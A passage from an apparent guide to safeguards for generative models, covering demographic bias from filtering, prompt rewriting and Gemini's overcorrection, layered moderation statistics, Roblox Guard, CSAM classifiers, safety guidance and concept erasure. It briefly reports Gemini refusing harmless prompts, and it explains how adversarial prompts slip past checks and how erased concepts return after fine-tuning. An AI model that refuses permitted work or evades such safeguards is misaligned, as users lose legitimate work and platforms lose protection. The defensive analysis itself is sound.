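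A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The list of slurs had flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%, compared with 5.7%) because it contains no terms for them. These rates would be much lower in ordinary text, since the study used only flagged sentences. The researchers also ran three guardrail models on the sentences, and all three flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often. A group that loses text from the training data can therefore lose more when the platform checks outputs.

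Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so a developer should not expect the same error rate. The students disagreed on 15% of the sentences. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work as degrading and keep others because sex workers would otherwise be missing from the data.

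Filters that don't look for harm can also change who is in a dataset. Developers of image models often use CLIP to score how well a caption fits its picture, and discard pairs with low scores. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face, an automatic tool had labelled 42.1% more faces male than female. After filtering, the figure was 63.9%, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%. The filter also discarded pairs at higher rates when their captions contained words such as "lesbian" and "transgender". These pictures had already passed a filter for explicit content, so a company that reweights its data only to correct for its safety filter would miss this additional loss.

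### What current models draw by default

A finished model reflects all of these filters, along with its original data and fine-tuning. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested two commercial models as they stood in late January 2026. Each model generated 400 pictures for each of four prompts that specify nothing about the person, such as "a person, photorealistic". An automatic tool then estimated the gender, race and age of each face.

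| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Men | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Average age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

The two models have opposite defaults for gender and almost the same default for race. The gender GPT Image drew depended heavily on wording, with men appearing 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and women 72.5% of the time for "someone". An audit that used only one of these prompts would have badly misjudged the bias. The tool's labels are estimates and allow for only two genders, but labelling errors are very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

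Since both companies keep their training data secret, outsiders can't tell whether these defaults come from the web, from filters or from later tuning. Only the developer, then, could probably correct them by reweighting the training data. A platform that licenses a model from another company has to fine-tune it, if the licence allows, or change the prompts.

### Balanced fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets a developer aim for any mix of people, including one absent from the original data. The simplest method is to train the model on a small dataset with the desired mix. Another is to penalise the model during training when the people it draws depart from the developer's target shares. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods reduce bias in pictures of professions and can handle several characteristics at once. However, these methods tend to spread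 the new mix to prompts where it doesn't belong.

Users of Adobe's image generator, Firefly, complained on social media that the term "drag queen" did not work reliably. According to Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, its staff responded by putting together a set of prompts about gender identity and training the model on it. Adobe says the results became less stereotyped and more varied in race, body type and age, but gives no figures. It also warns against long lists of blocked words, because generative models do not understand nuance.

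A company that trains a model on a balanced set of harmless pictures should test the model's safety again afterwards, because the pictures could make it less safe, as the harmless set in *No Safe Dose* did.

### Adding words to the prompt

Changing the prompt takes much less work than changing the model. If a user asks for "a doctor", a program can add "female" or "South Asian" before the prompt reaches the model. The program can produce almost any demographic mix over many requests by choosing the words at random each time. This needs no new training, and the company can adjust the mix in minutes. But a program that adds words to every prompt will also add them where they don't fit, such as "female" to "a pope".

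Google's Gemini chatbot showed this kind of error in February 2024, three weeks after it began generating pictures of people. Users posted its pictures of racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and of female popes. Google then stopped the feature, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day, a Google senior vice president acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

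Google blamed two faults. Its efforts to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", as Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google attributed the problems to tuning and did not say whether it had added words to prompts, although adding them indiscriminately would be expected to produce similar results.

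Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff. He promised better testing and changes to how Google launches products. Testing should have caught the problem, since historical figures are an obvious request for an image generator. But a test limited to prompts for doctors and chief executives would have missed it, and might well have given the model a high score for diversity.

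### DivBench

Friedrich and colleagues designed a benchmark, DivBench, that penalises both too little variety and too much. Of its 60 entries, 20 leave gender and race open ("farmer", "ceo"), 20 fix the gender, either by definition ("actress") or by an institution's rules ("pope"), and 20 fix the race ("maasai person"). The researchers generated 100 pictures for each entry and had a vision-language model label the people.

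They scored the results with adapted versions of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups a model draws that fit the entry, and recall is the share of the fitting groups that it draws. If a model draws both men and women as popes, its gender precision for that entry is one half, because only men fit. If it draws only men as chief executives, its precision is perfect but its recall is one half. Neither measure accounts for proportions, so in principle a model could score perfectly on both by drawing 99 male chief executives and one female.

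Nearly all the models had high precision, but most had low recall, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Google's Imagen 3. Imagen 3 is the successor to Imagen 2, which Thurrott reports was behind the Gemini feature. So by mid-2025 the typical fault was again too little variety. Firefly had the highest recall and the best combined score, but it was also the most likely to change a characteristic that the prompt had specified. A combined score can therefore rank a model with Gemini's fault first.

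The researchers then tried three ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures. One pushed each picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race during generation, whatever the prompt. This increased recall but lowered precision. For the other two, a language model first identified which characteristics the prompt left open. It filled in a sentence about the person's likely gender and descent several times, and a program took the majority answer. One method then steered the picture, and the other rewrote the prompt.

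Rewriting the prompt scored highest on precision, recall and the combined score. It beat the unmodified model on precision, probably because it spells out facts that the image model might miss, such as that a pope is a man. This is good evidence that context matters more than the amount of diversity a company adds, but weaker evidence about how often rewriting would fail on a live service, where people write prompts longer and more unusual than "farmer".

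The benchmark also shows how hard it is to decide which prompts imply a particular race. It treats "roman legionary" and "olympic medal winner" as having a fixed race, though Rome recruited on three continents and Olympic medallists come from all over the world. A language model makes the same kind of judgement whenever it rewrites a prompt, usually without the user seeing it. A platform could reduce this problem by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them edit it.

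### Letting users choose

Pinterest has used both automatic variety and user controls in its search, though not in a generative model. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes the automatic part. A program first decides whether a search calls for a range of skin tones (for example, a search for shirts but not one for sofas). If it does, Pinterest retrieves pictures with different skin tones and ranks them to balance variety against relevance.

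Its main measure is the share of searches for which every skin-tone range appears at least once among the top results. Ten results with seven pictures from one range and one from each of the other three would therefore count the same as a more even split. In live tests, variety rose and engagement stayed the same or improved. But Silva and colleagues point out that ranking cannot make up for pictures the collection lacks, which is also the main limitation of reweighting.

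Users can also narrow the results themselves by choosing a range of skin tones, a hair pattern or a body type. Pinterest (2024) reports that people who used the body-type control had 66% higher engagement per session than those who didn't. People who use such a control are probably more engaged already, so the control may have caused little of that difference. Google has offered a similar option for skin tone in image searches about make-up.

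An image generator could offer the same kind of menu. Users could then get what they want, and the company would avoid Gemini's error because nothing would change unless the user chose it. But most people leave settings alone, so the company still has to decide what they see by default.

### What should the mix be?

Companies disagree about whom a model should depict, and technical methods can't settle it. Adobe aims to match population shares. It sets the distribution of race and skin tone for each region, so that a prompt like "woman" produces people who resemble those who live there. This gives the company a standard outside its own opinions, but it must still choose which population to match. For "a ceo", it could use everyone in the country or only the country's chief executives, and the second choice would preserve the imbalance that critics object to.

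Equal shares avoid that choice and require no statistics. The random method in Friedrich's experiments gave "male" and "female" the same probability. With race, however, the result depends on how the categories are defined. DivBench has four (African, East Asian, Indian and Western), so equal shares would mean 25% each. Splitting one of them in two would make five categories with 20% each, so the group that was split would appear in 40% of the pictures.

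The two standards can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. If 20% of the people in a profession are women and a model draws women 30% of the time, it shows too many women relative to the profession but too few relative to equal shares.

After the Gemini episode, Google emphasised that someone who requests "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, as 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’* reports. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, and it should take priority over any target for the demographic mix. It also applies when a prompt implies who should be depicted, such as a request for a pope. But it doesn't determine whom to depict for prompts like "a teacher", where the model's defaults matter.

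The dispute therefore concerns only prompts that don't specify characteristics such as the person's race or gender. For the most general of these, matching population shares and showing groups equally often require the same correction. A model that draws "a person" as white 96% of the time is far from both the world's population and an equal split, and so is one that makes 94% of people women. A company can correct defaults this extreme before choosing a standard.

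## How are prompts and outputs checked while users create?

A model trained on clean, well-balanced data can still produce forbidden content, so companies also check requests and results while people use the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the sequence in ChatGPT's image generator. A classifier scores the request, and the service refuses it if it seems to break the rules. Otherwise, a model OpenAI trained to reason about its policies checks the text again, along with any uploaded picture. The generator then makes the image, and the reasoning model checks it before the user sees it.

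### What each check can detect

A user might upload a photo of a girl at a birthday party and write "put a glass of wine in her hand". The photo is harmless on its own, and so is the text, because "her" could be an adult. Together they break a rule against showing children with alcohol. A check of the text alone will miss this, but a check of the finished picture may catch it.

Suppose the user names a local teacher and asks for a picture of him being led away in handcuffs. The picture could come from any police drama, so only the prompt shows that the man is meant to be a real person.

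Hash matching works best on uploads, since editing may change a known picture too much for its hash to match. The platform can also use the upload check to detect when a request would alter a photograph of a real person rather than depict an invented one. Only the output check can catch content nobody asked for, such as nudity that a model adds to an innocent beach scene.

After each check, the platform decides whether to show the result, blur it, refuse the request or send the case to a human reviewer. Blurring suits a picture that the policy allows but some viewers would rather avoid, such as a gory film prop. The platform must not show illegal material to anyone, even blurred.

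Human review is too slow to do while a user waits for a picture, but a reviewer can decide later whether the picture may go public or the account should be closed. Roblox reserves human reviewers for rare cases, complex investigations, appeals and improving its classifiers. It acts on notices of illegal content in a median of ten minutes. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to have people review the highest-confidence and most serious flags.

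### How much does a second check add?

The benefit of a second check depends on whether it catches what the first one missed:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two checks each catch 90% of unsafe items and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the second catches only half of what got past the first, they miss 10% × 50%, or 5%, which is five times as much unsafe material. This can happen even if the second check catches 90% when tested alone. Two checks are likely to share errors if the same company trained them on similar examples, or if some scenes are hard to judge.

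OpenAI measured this overlap for its image generator in April 2026. It used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader decided which images broke the policy by taking the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI tested both the ordinary "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing.

| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
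| Images that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

In instant mode, if the checks' errors had been independent, about 20 of the 685 images (2.9%) would have gotten through. In fact 27 did, so the checks tended to miss some of the same images, but the prompt check was still well worth having. In thinking mode, the result was close to what we would expect if the errors were independent.

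The service was about equally safe in both modes, with just under 1% of all images breaking the policy and escaping both checks. The filters' recall, the share of forbidden images they caught, was much lower in thinking mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn bad requests into acceptable pictures, so it made far fewer forbidden images, and those it did make were harder to catch. Recall can therefore fall because the generator has become safer, so it is a poor way to compare filters on different generators.

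OpenAI's summary figures of 99.1% and 99.2% "safe output" include all the images that never broke the policy. Adversarial prompts can still get forbidden images past both checks. The system card gives no false positive rate for these checks. An acceptable image has to pass every check, so each extra check tends to increase over-blocking.

### A guardrail model that takes the rules as input

Roblox has many young users, and its rules are stricter than those of most services. Its Text Generation API lets game developers use a language model to write a character's dialogue or run a tutorial. Roblox built Roblox Guard 1.0 to check what players type to these models and what the models reply, and released the filter's weights.

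In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain how they built a moderation model at Roblox. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with about eight billion weights, to judge whether a prompt or reply breaks a policy. When judging a reply, the model also gets the prompt, because "yes, that would work" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

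Many guardrail models learn a fixed list of forbidden categories during training, so a company that changes its rules has to label new examples and retrain the model. Roblox Guard instead receives a taxonomy, a written list of categories, along with the text it has to classify. In principle, a company can use the same model for different products and change only the taxonomy. For instance, conversation about dating may be fine in a product for adults and unacceptable in one for children.

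For this to work, the model must learn to base its answer on the rules it receives. Nandwana and colleagues combined three public safety datasets with their own data, and kept each dataset's original categories instead of merging them into one list. They also varied the order of the verdict, category and explanation so that the model would not depend on one format.

About 174,000 of the 384,000 training examples were synthetic. One language model received Roblox's policy and wrote prompts that might lead a chatbot to break it. Three other models replied, and more models judged whether the replies broke the policy. This let the researchers cover Roblox's unusual rules without using players' conversations.

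Roblox Guard's weak point is the labelling of its training data. The researchers compared their judging models with GPT-4o, which caught 90.4% of the violations that human experts had identified but also flagged 9.3% of the acceptable examples. If the judging models made similar errors, Roblox Guard was trained on many thousands of wrong labels.

Roughly two-thirds of the training examples include reasoning text. A model called DeepSeek-R1 used the relevant category definitions to explain why each example did or didn't break the rules. These explanations connect each message to a particular rule, which a bare label doesn't do. The researchers hoped this would help Roblox Guard apply rules it had not trained on. In their speed test, Roblox Guard's whole answer was 20 tokens long, so it probably does little reasoning of this kind when it checks a live conversation.

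### What happened when the researchers removed each ingredient

To find out which parts of the training mattered, Nandwana and colleagues trained three more versions, each without one ingredient. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Test | Full model | No synthetic data | No reasoning text | One fixed format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RobloxGuard-Eval | 79.6% | 20.3% | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 70.3% | 49.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
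| Aegis 2.0 replies | 86.0% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| HarmBench | 85.7% | no valid result | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9% | 64.5% | 71.0% | 69.1% |
| XSTest | 86.4% | 77.1% | 87.6% | 83.4% |

The synthetic data made by far the largest difference. Without it, the score on RobloxGuard-Eval, the company's own test, fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. The model trained without this data still received the written taxonomy during the test, but it had never trained on examples based on Roblox's policy. This casts serious doubt on whether a company can simply give a guardrail model new rules. The model seems to need training on similar rules first.

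The evidence that the reasoning text helps is mixed. Removing it lowered the score on ten of the thirteen tests, by as much as 4.4 percentage points, but raised it on the other three, including Roblox's own. Nandwana and colleagues call the text critical for unfamiliar kinds of content, but scores rose without it on two of the four tests they single out as unfamiliar. They suggest that it helps less when violations are obvious. They don't report repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

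OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes another model that takes a written policy as input. Its larger version scored 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation test, well above Roblox Guard, and 79.3% on Toxic Chat, almost the same as Roblox Guard's 79.1%. But OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than a model that works directly from the policy, which fits Roblox's experience with its synthetic data. A platform might use a written policy to respond quickly to a new problem, then train a dedicated classifier once it has enough examples.

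### Roblox's test of its own model

Roblox published RobloxGuard-Eval so that others could test guardrail models against a more detailed policy. Its staff attacked language models to find weaknesses, and three policy experts labelled each resulting pair of prompt and reply. At least two had to agree on a label. The company's announcement describes 2,873 examples and 25 subcategories (the paper counts 2,872 examples). The scores were:

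| Model | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---:|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |

Roblox built both the test and the winning model, and it based the model's synthetic training data on the policy that the test covers. The other models had no such training. About a third of the violating examples concern political figures, sensitive real-world events, profanity or attempts to direct users off the platform, which a general-purpose guardrail may have good reason to allow. That can't fully explain a score as low as 3.5%, since most of the other examples involve familiar harms such as hate speech and terrorism. Still, the ranking is better evidence of how well each model fits Roblox's rules than of how well it detects dangerous content in general.

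The test also has few examples of some violations that matter to Roblox. Only 14 of the 892 examples that break a rule involve child exploitation, so a model could miss all of them and its overall score would hardly change. Seven categories have five examples or fewer, and three of the 25 have none.

Roblox Guard came first or tied for first on nine of the thirteen tests. Five of those nine come from the same families of datasets as its training examples, and a sixth is Roblox's own. The model came last of seven on OpenAI's moderation test and second to last on XSTest, which measures exaggerated caution. The paper gives only F1 scores, so readers can't tell how many acceptable messages the model would block.

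### How fast does a check have to be?

Roblox Guard took an average of 0.87 seconds to judge an exchange of typical length. That delay is tolerable for a game character's reply, which already takes time to generate, but the model is far too slow for the volume of messages players send one another. Roblox's filter for personal information alone handles 370,000 requests a second at peak times. If each took 0.87 seconds, more than 320,000 checks would be in progress at once.

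For chat, Roblox uses many small models, each for a particular type of violation. Its engineers train small models to imitate large ones (distillation) and store the weights with less numerical precision (quantization). These methods let Roblox block a message within milliseconds, though such small models are usually worse at understanding context.

Roblox's voice classifier can take up to 15 seconds, which is too slow to stop a remark, so the company warns the speaker on screen instead. Further violations can lead to a time-out or suspension. Acting after a remark can still change later behaviour. Roblox reports that suspensions reduce repeat offences for up to three weeks. When it tried notifications and time-outs for text chat inside games, the number of messages its filters blocked fell by a modest 5%.

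### Live video

Companies used to be able to check a finished AI-generated video before showing it to the user, but this is impossible when the user watches the video as the model makes it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that Runway, a company that makes video generators, designed and tested for this situation before releasing its live models.

Runway first checks the user's prompt and any uploaded material. Once generation starts, it sends frames to a fast classifier and stops the stream if a frame breaks the rules. It then checks the whole video before the user can download or share it.

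The classifier, Zentropi's CoPE-B, has about 25 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes it nearly as fast as a much smaller model. A check takes less than half a second on average, but at 24 frames a second, a half-second delay would still let the viewer see about 12 forbidden frames. In Runway's tests, the check on inputs stopped the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes produced a glimpse of nudity before the stream ended. McDowell gives no recall or false positive rate.

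The final check is necessary because a video can be harmful even when each of its frames looks harmless. One frame may show a raised hand and another a man sitting on the floor, while the full sequence shows the hand hitting the man repeatedly. A frame of someone opening a medicine bottle could come from an advertisement or a scene of self-harm. A classifier that scores each frame separately does not capture the order of events or the connection between them.

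Checking the whole clip protects anyone who might receive a copy, but it comes too late for the person who watched it live. The problem would be larger on a user-content platform that lets people broadcast generated video live, because thousands of viewers could see those frames before the stream stopped.

### Finding new child sexual abuse images

Hash matching cannot find new CSAM, including newly generated images, so a platform also needs a CSAM classifier. An ordinary moderation service isn't a substitute. OpenAI, for example, tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model, and that model's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

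*Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes two main ways to build such a classifier. Developers with legal access to confirmed abuse images can train on them. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids handling illegal images. But this method can miss abuse if the child's face is out of view or the picture contains no explicit nudity.

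In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier trained on material from past cases with help from NCMEC, the US child protection centre. The classifier estimates whether an image is CSAM and separately indicates whether AI may have generated it. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

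In a hypothetical case where the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 200. Precision would rise from 20% to about 38%, so reviewers would look at fewer images for each case they confirm, and the platform would wrongly suspect fewer users. Recall would stay the same, so the children whose images the old tool missed would be no better protected.

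Three companies that tried the classifier early reported different kinds of results, so their figures can't be compared directly. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a company may decide not to ban someone even when a flag is correct.

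OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations that it approves. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes open safety software and supplies a free program for both tasks. ROOST also points out that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video, and that precision in a prepared test can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

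OpenAI's published results also show a large racial gap in detection. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier caught 61.3% of the abuse images in the test that were tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed images tagged as showing Black children about two and a half to four times as often. If the test resembles real cases, abuse of Black children is considerably more likely to go unnoticed.

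Camille François, who co-wrote the article, works at ROOST, which helped launch the tool. The article praises OpenAI for publishing the results but says the company should investigate the gap and show improvement. Other developers of CSAM classifiers have not published comparable documentation, so platforms can't tell whether another tool would protect these children better.

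## How can a platform limit what its model is able to make?

No check on prompts and outputs catches everything, so it helps if the model makes fewer forbidden pictures. A platform can offer a tool for one narrow task instead of a general generator. If it wants a general generator, it can steer each picture away from unsafe content during generation, or edit the weights so that the model no longer draws a particular thing.

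A general image generator accepts any prompt, so its makers can't foresee everything people will ask for. A platform can prevent most misuse by offering a narrow tool instead, one that accepts only a few kinds of input and changes only part of a picture. This doesn't require a classifier to recognise the misuse, but users can do much less with the tool. Wang and colleagues consider large general models the best option for open-ended image generation, and recommend narrow ones for products with strict requirements. Pinterest's main requirement was accuracy, because changing how a product looks in an advertisement could mislead buyers.

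### Pinterest's advertising tools, step by step

Canvas's background tool works on products photographed against plain white:

1. Eligibility. A program accepts only pictures with a mostly white background and no people. It also rejects pictures that tend to go wrong, such as those dominated by text or with part of the product out of frame.
2. Cut-out. A segmentation model separates the product from its background.
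3. Prompt. A vision-language model looks at the product and writes several descriptions of backgrounds, from plain colours to everyday settings.
4. Generation. Canvas fills in the area around the product, making two small candidates from different prompts.
5. Selection. A reward model, trained on past reviewers' decisions to predict defects, picks the better candidate. Pinterest drops products whose candidates all score very badly.
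6. Finishing. Another version of Canvas triples the resolution, and a program pastes the original product back on top.
7. Human review. Two trained people examine the image independently, and either can reject it.

The other tool extends a picture at the top and bottom, because taller pictures often do better in Pinterest's columns. It also excludes people, and the reviewers check for any that the program missed.

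The tools don't accept pictures of people, so nobody can use them to make a fake nude of a classmate. Users also can't enter adversarial prompts, because a model writes the prompts. Fine-tuning alone would not give the same protection, since each narrow variant starts from a general model and can probably still make much of what that model can. The eligibility check covers only the input, so reviewers still have to catch anything unsuitable that Canvas adds to a background.

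### What Pinterest measured

Wang and colleagues compared Canvas with three outside models on 996 products, giving all four the same prompts. Two people reviewed each image, and the table shows the share in which neither found a defect:

| Model | Product | Background | Whole image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Canvas | 84.0% | 54.9% | 47.2% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 74.6% | 55.9% | 42.5% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 53.4% | 55.8% | 28.2% |
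| GPT-Image 1.5 | 52.9% | 50.8% | 26.2% |

Canvas's overall lead of 4.7 points comes entirely from preserving the product better. Its backgrounds were no better than those of Nano Banana or FLUX. The lead is probably real, though sampling error makes its size quite uncertain. Canvas ran without its usual step of choosing between candidate images, so its images in production should be somewhat better. Even so, a defect rate above 50% shows why Pinterest does not publish these images unchecked.

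The engagement gains of 18.0% for new backgrounds and 12.5% for extended pictures are increases in click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. For backgrounds, this rate rose from about 0.71% to 0.84%. The rate of clicks that lasted at least 30 seconds rose by only 7.6% for backgrounds and 6.8% for extended pictures, so many of the extra clicks were brief.

These results measure quality and engagement, not harm. An image can have no visible defects and attract many clicks but still be offensive. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the tools generate unsafe content, so the argument that the tools are safe depends on their design.

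### Why human review is the main cost

Pinterest tried using vision-language models as reviewers, but they did not reliably detect subtle defects. Human review now costs more than computing. Generating two candidates instead of one adds about 20% to the running time and yields 7% more acceptable images, without giving reviewers more images to check. Generating eight raises that gain only to 10%.

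For the background tool, each reviewer looks at the original for about five seconds and the new image for another five, then answers two questions. If the answers also take five seconds, each image needs 30 seconds of human work. A service that made a million images a day would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, not counting breaks or appeals.

Pinterest can afford this cost for advertising because it reviews an image once and can then show it thousands of times, and the advertiser can wait for the review. A picture that a user makes for six friends would need the same 30 seconds of review but is worth far less to the company. Reviewers cannot check every output when the product is live video, chatbot replies or game characters' speech, because these have to appear almost immediately. Many users would also object to strangers looking at pictures they made in private.

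### Steering a picture away from unsafe content

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to make a general image model safer without retraining it. They built the method for Stable Diffusion, whose developers had kept images in its training data that LAION's classifier marked as possibly unsafe.

The method extends the guidance formula that amplifies a prompt's effect. At each step, the model makes an additional prediction for a fixed list of unsafe words, such as "nudity", "cruelty" and "weapons". The program then subtracts the pull of those words:

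guided prediction = prediction without text + *s* × [(prediction with prompt − prediction without text) − *m* × (prediction with unsafe words − prediction without text)]

The program calculates *m* separately for each part of the picture's compressed form. *m* is zero where the prompt doesn't lead towards the unsafe words, so the rest of the picture should change little. The program can wait a few steps before making corrections, to preserve the overall layout. If the picture would otherwise show nudity, a medium setting might add a bikini and a stronger one a dress.

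Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 prompts from real users, generating ten images for each. Two classifiers flagged 39% of the images from ordinary Stable Diffusion. Guidance lowered this to 29% at the weakest setting and 9% at the strongest. The classifiers' false positive rate was also roughly 9%, so many of the remaining flags may have been false alarms. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive wording would have let nearly all of them through.

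Guidance also reduced one kind of bias. Without it, the prompt "japanese body" produced nude images more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. With strong guidance, these rates fell to 12% and about 9%, respectively.

The evidence on picture quality is mixed. Scores on a standard automatic measure worsened steadily as guidance got stronger. In a user study, people rated the guided image as equal or better about 63% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a slight preference for guidance. But that figure counts every tie in favour of guidance, so it doesn't establish a preference.

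Guidance relies on what the model has learned about unsafe content, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such content from the training data. The experiment with 4chan posts led to similar advice for language models. However, Schramowski and colleagues also tried guidance on a later version of Stable Diffusion, trained on data filtered for sexual content, and found that combining filtering with guidance worked even better.

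### When categories of harm interfere

A company would naturally put every forbidden category into the list of unsafe words. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, found that this can badly weaken the protection. They applied Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different lists and measured the share of harmful images:

| Guidance away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
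|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Guidance against sexual content alone almost eliminated harmful images from sexual prompts, but guidance against all seven categories at once left nearly half of the images harmful. Each category pushes the image in its own direction, and these pushes partly cancel out when the program combines them. Guidance against hate alone made the results for sexual prompts slightly worse than no guidance.

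Xiang and colleagues propose steering away from only the most relevant category at each step. They report that this lowers the harmful rate by up to 15.4% compared with existing methods. A platform that uses a combined list should at least test each category separately, because a failure like the one for sexual prompts might not show in the average.

A company that runs its own model can use guidance to forbid a new concept without retraining, as *SP-Guard* (2025) points out, though the extra calculations slow generation and the settings need tuning. Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, criticise existing methods for intervening indiscriminately across the whole picture, which lowers its quality and can change its meaning. Their method monitors the picture as it forms and intervenes only when and where it detects harm.

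### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes the model's weights, so unlike guidance, it still applies when someone downloads them. It takes far less compute than retraining on filtered data and doesn't slow down image generation.

One of the best-known methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), dates from 2023. It uses the original model to teach an edited copy to move away from the concept when a prompt mentions it:

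new prediction for the concept = old prediction without text − *η* × (old prediction for the concept − old prediction without text)

This is the guidance formula with a minus sign, and a larger *η* moves the targets further from the concept. Engineers train the copy until its predictions match these targets, and it can then avoid the concept without a guidance program. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a narrower version of ESD changes only the layers that connect words to the picture, while a broader one changes the other layers. Another method, Unified Concept Editing, calculates the new weights directly instead of training the model, and the calculation includes terms to protect other concepts.

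Erasing a concept from a model often damages things the company wanted to keep. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found that erasure can affect related concepts and make attributes leak from one object to another. For example, if a company erased "sofa", a request for a blue sofa beside a wooden table might produce a blue table. They also found that indirect or related descriptions could still produce the erased concept, so a test that uses only the concept's usual name will overstate the protection.

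Erasure also often fails to last. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes brief retraining meant to restore Van Gogh's style to models from which six methods had erased it. Afterward, one method still kept the style out of 72.5% of test images, down from 92%. Four others kept it out of only 1.5% to 18.5%. The paper's own method fell from 99% to zero, a drop its developers suggest could be useful if a company no longer needs the erasure. A high score at release therefore doesn't show how long the erasure will last. Erased nudity or violence may also behave differently from an erased art style.

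An erased concept can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. *Projected Gradient Unlearning* cites an earlier study in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content for every erasure method the researchers examined. *Erased or Dormant* (2025) concludes from similar results that erasure often changes only the model's surface behaviour and leaves its ability to generate the concept intact.

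*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why erased concepts can return after fine-tuning. The researchers studied attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of the picture and the prompt, and found that some change very little during ordinary fine-tuning. If engineers fine-tune a model after erasing a concept, the output of these stable heads moves back close to what it was before the erasure. The researchers therefore erase the concept elsewhere in the model and leave these heads unchanged, and they report that the erasure lasts longer as a result.

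As with data filtering, a company should test an erasure again after the last round of fine-tuning. If it keeps the weights private and doesn't let users fine-tune them, it has much less reason to worry that someone will deliberately restore what it erased.

Erasure is also little help against abuse of a private person, because the user can supply the face.

### Requiring consent for a real person's likeness

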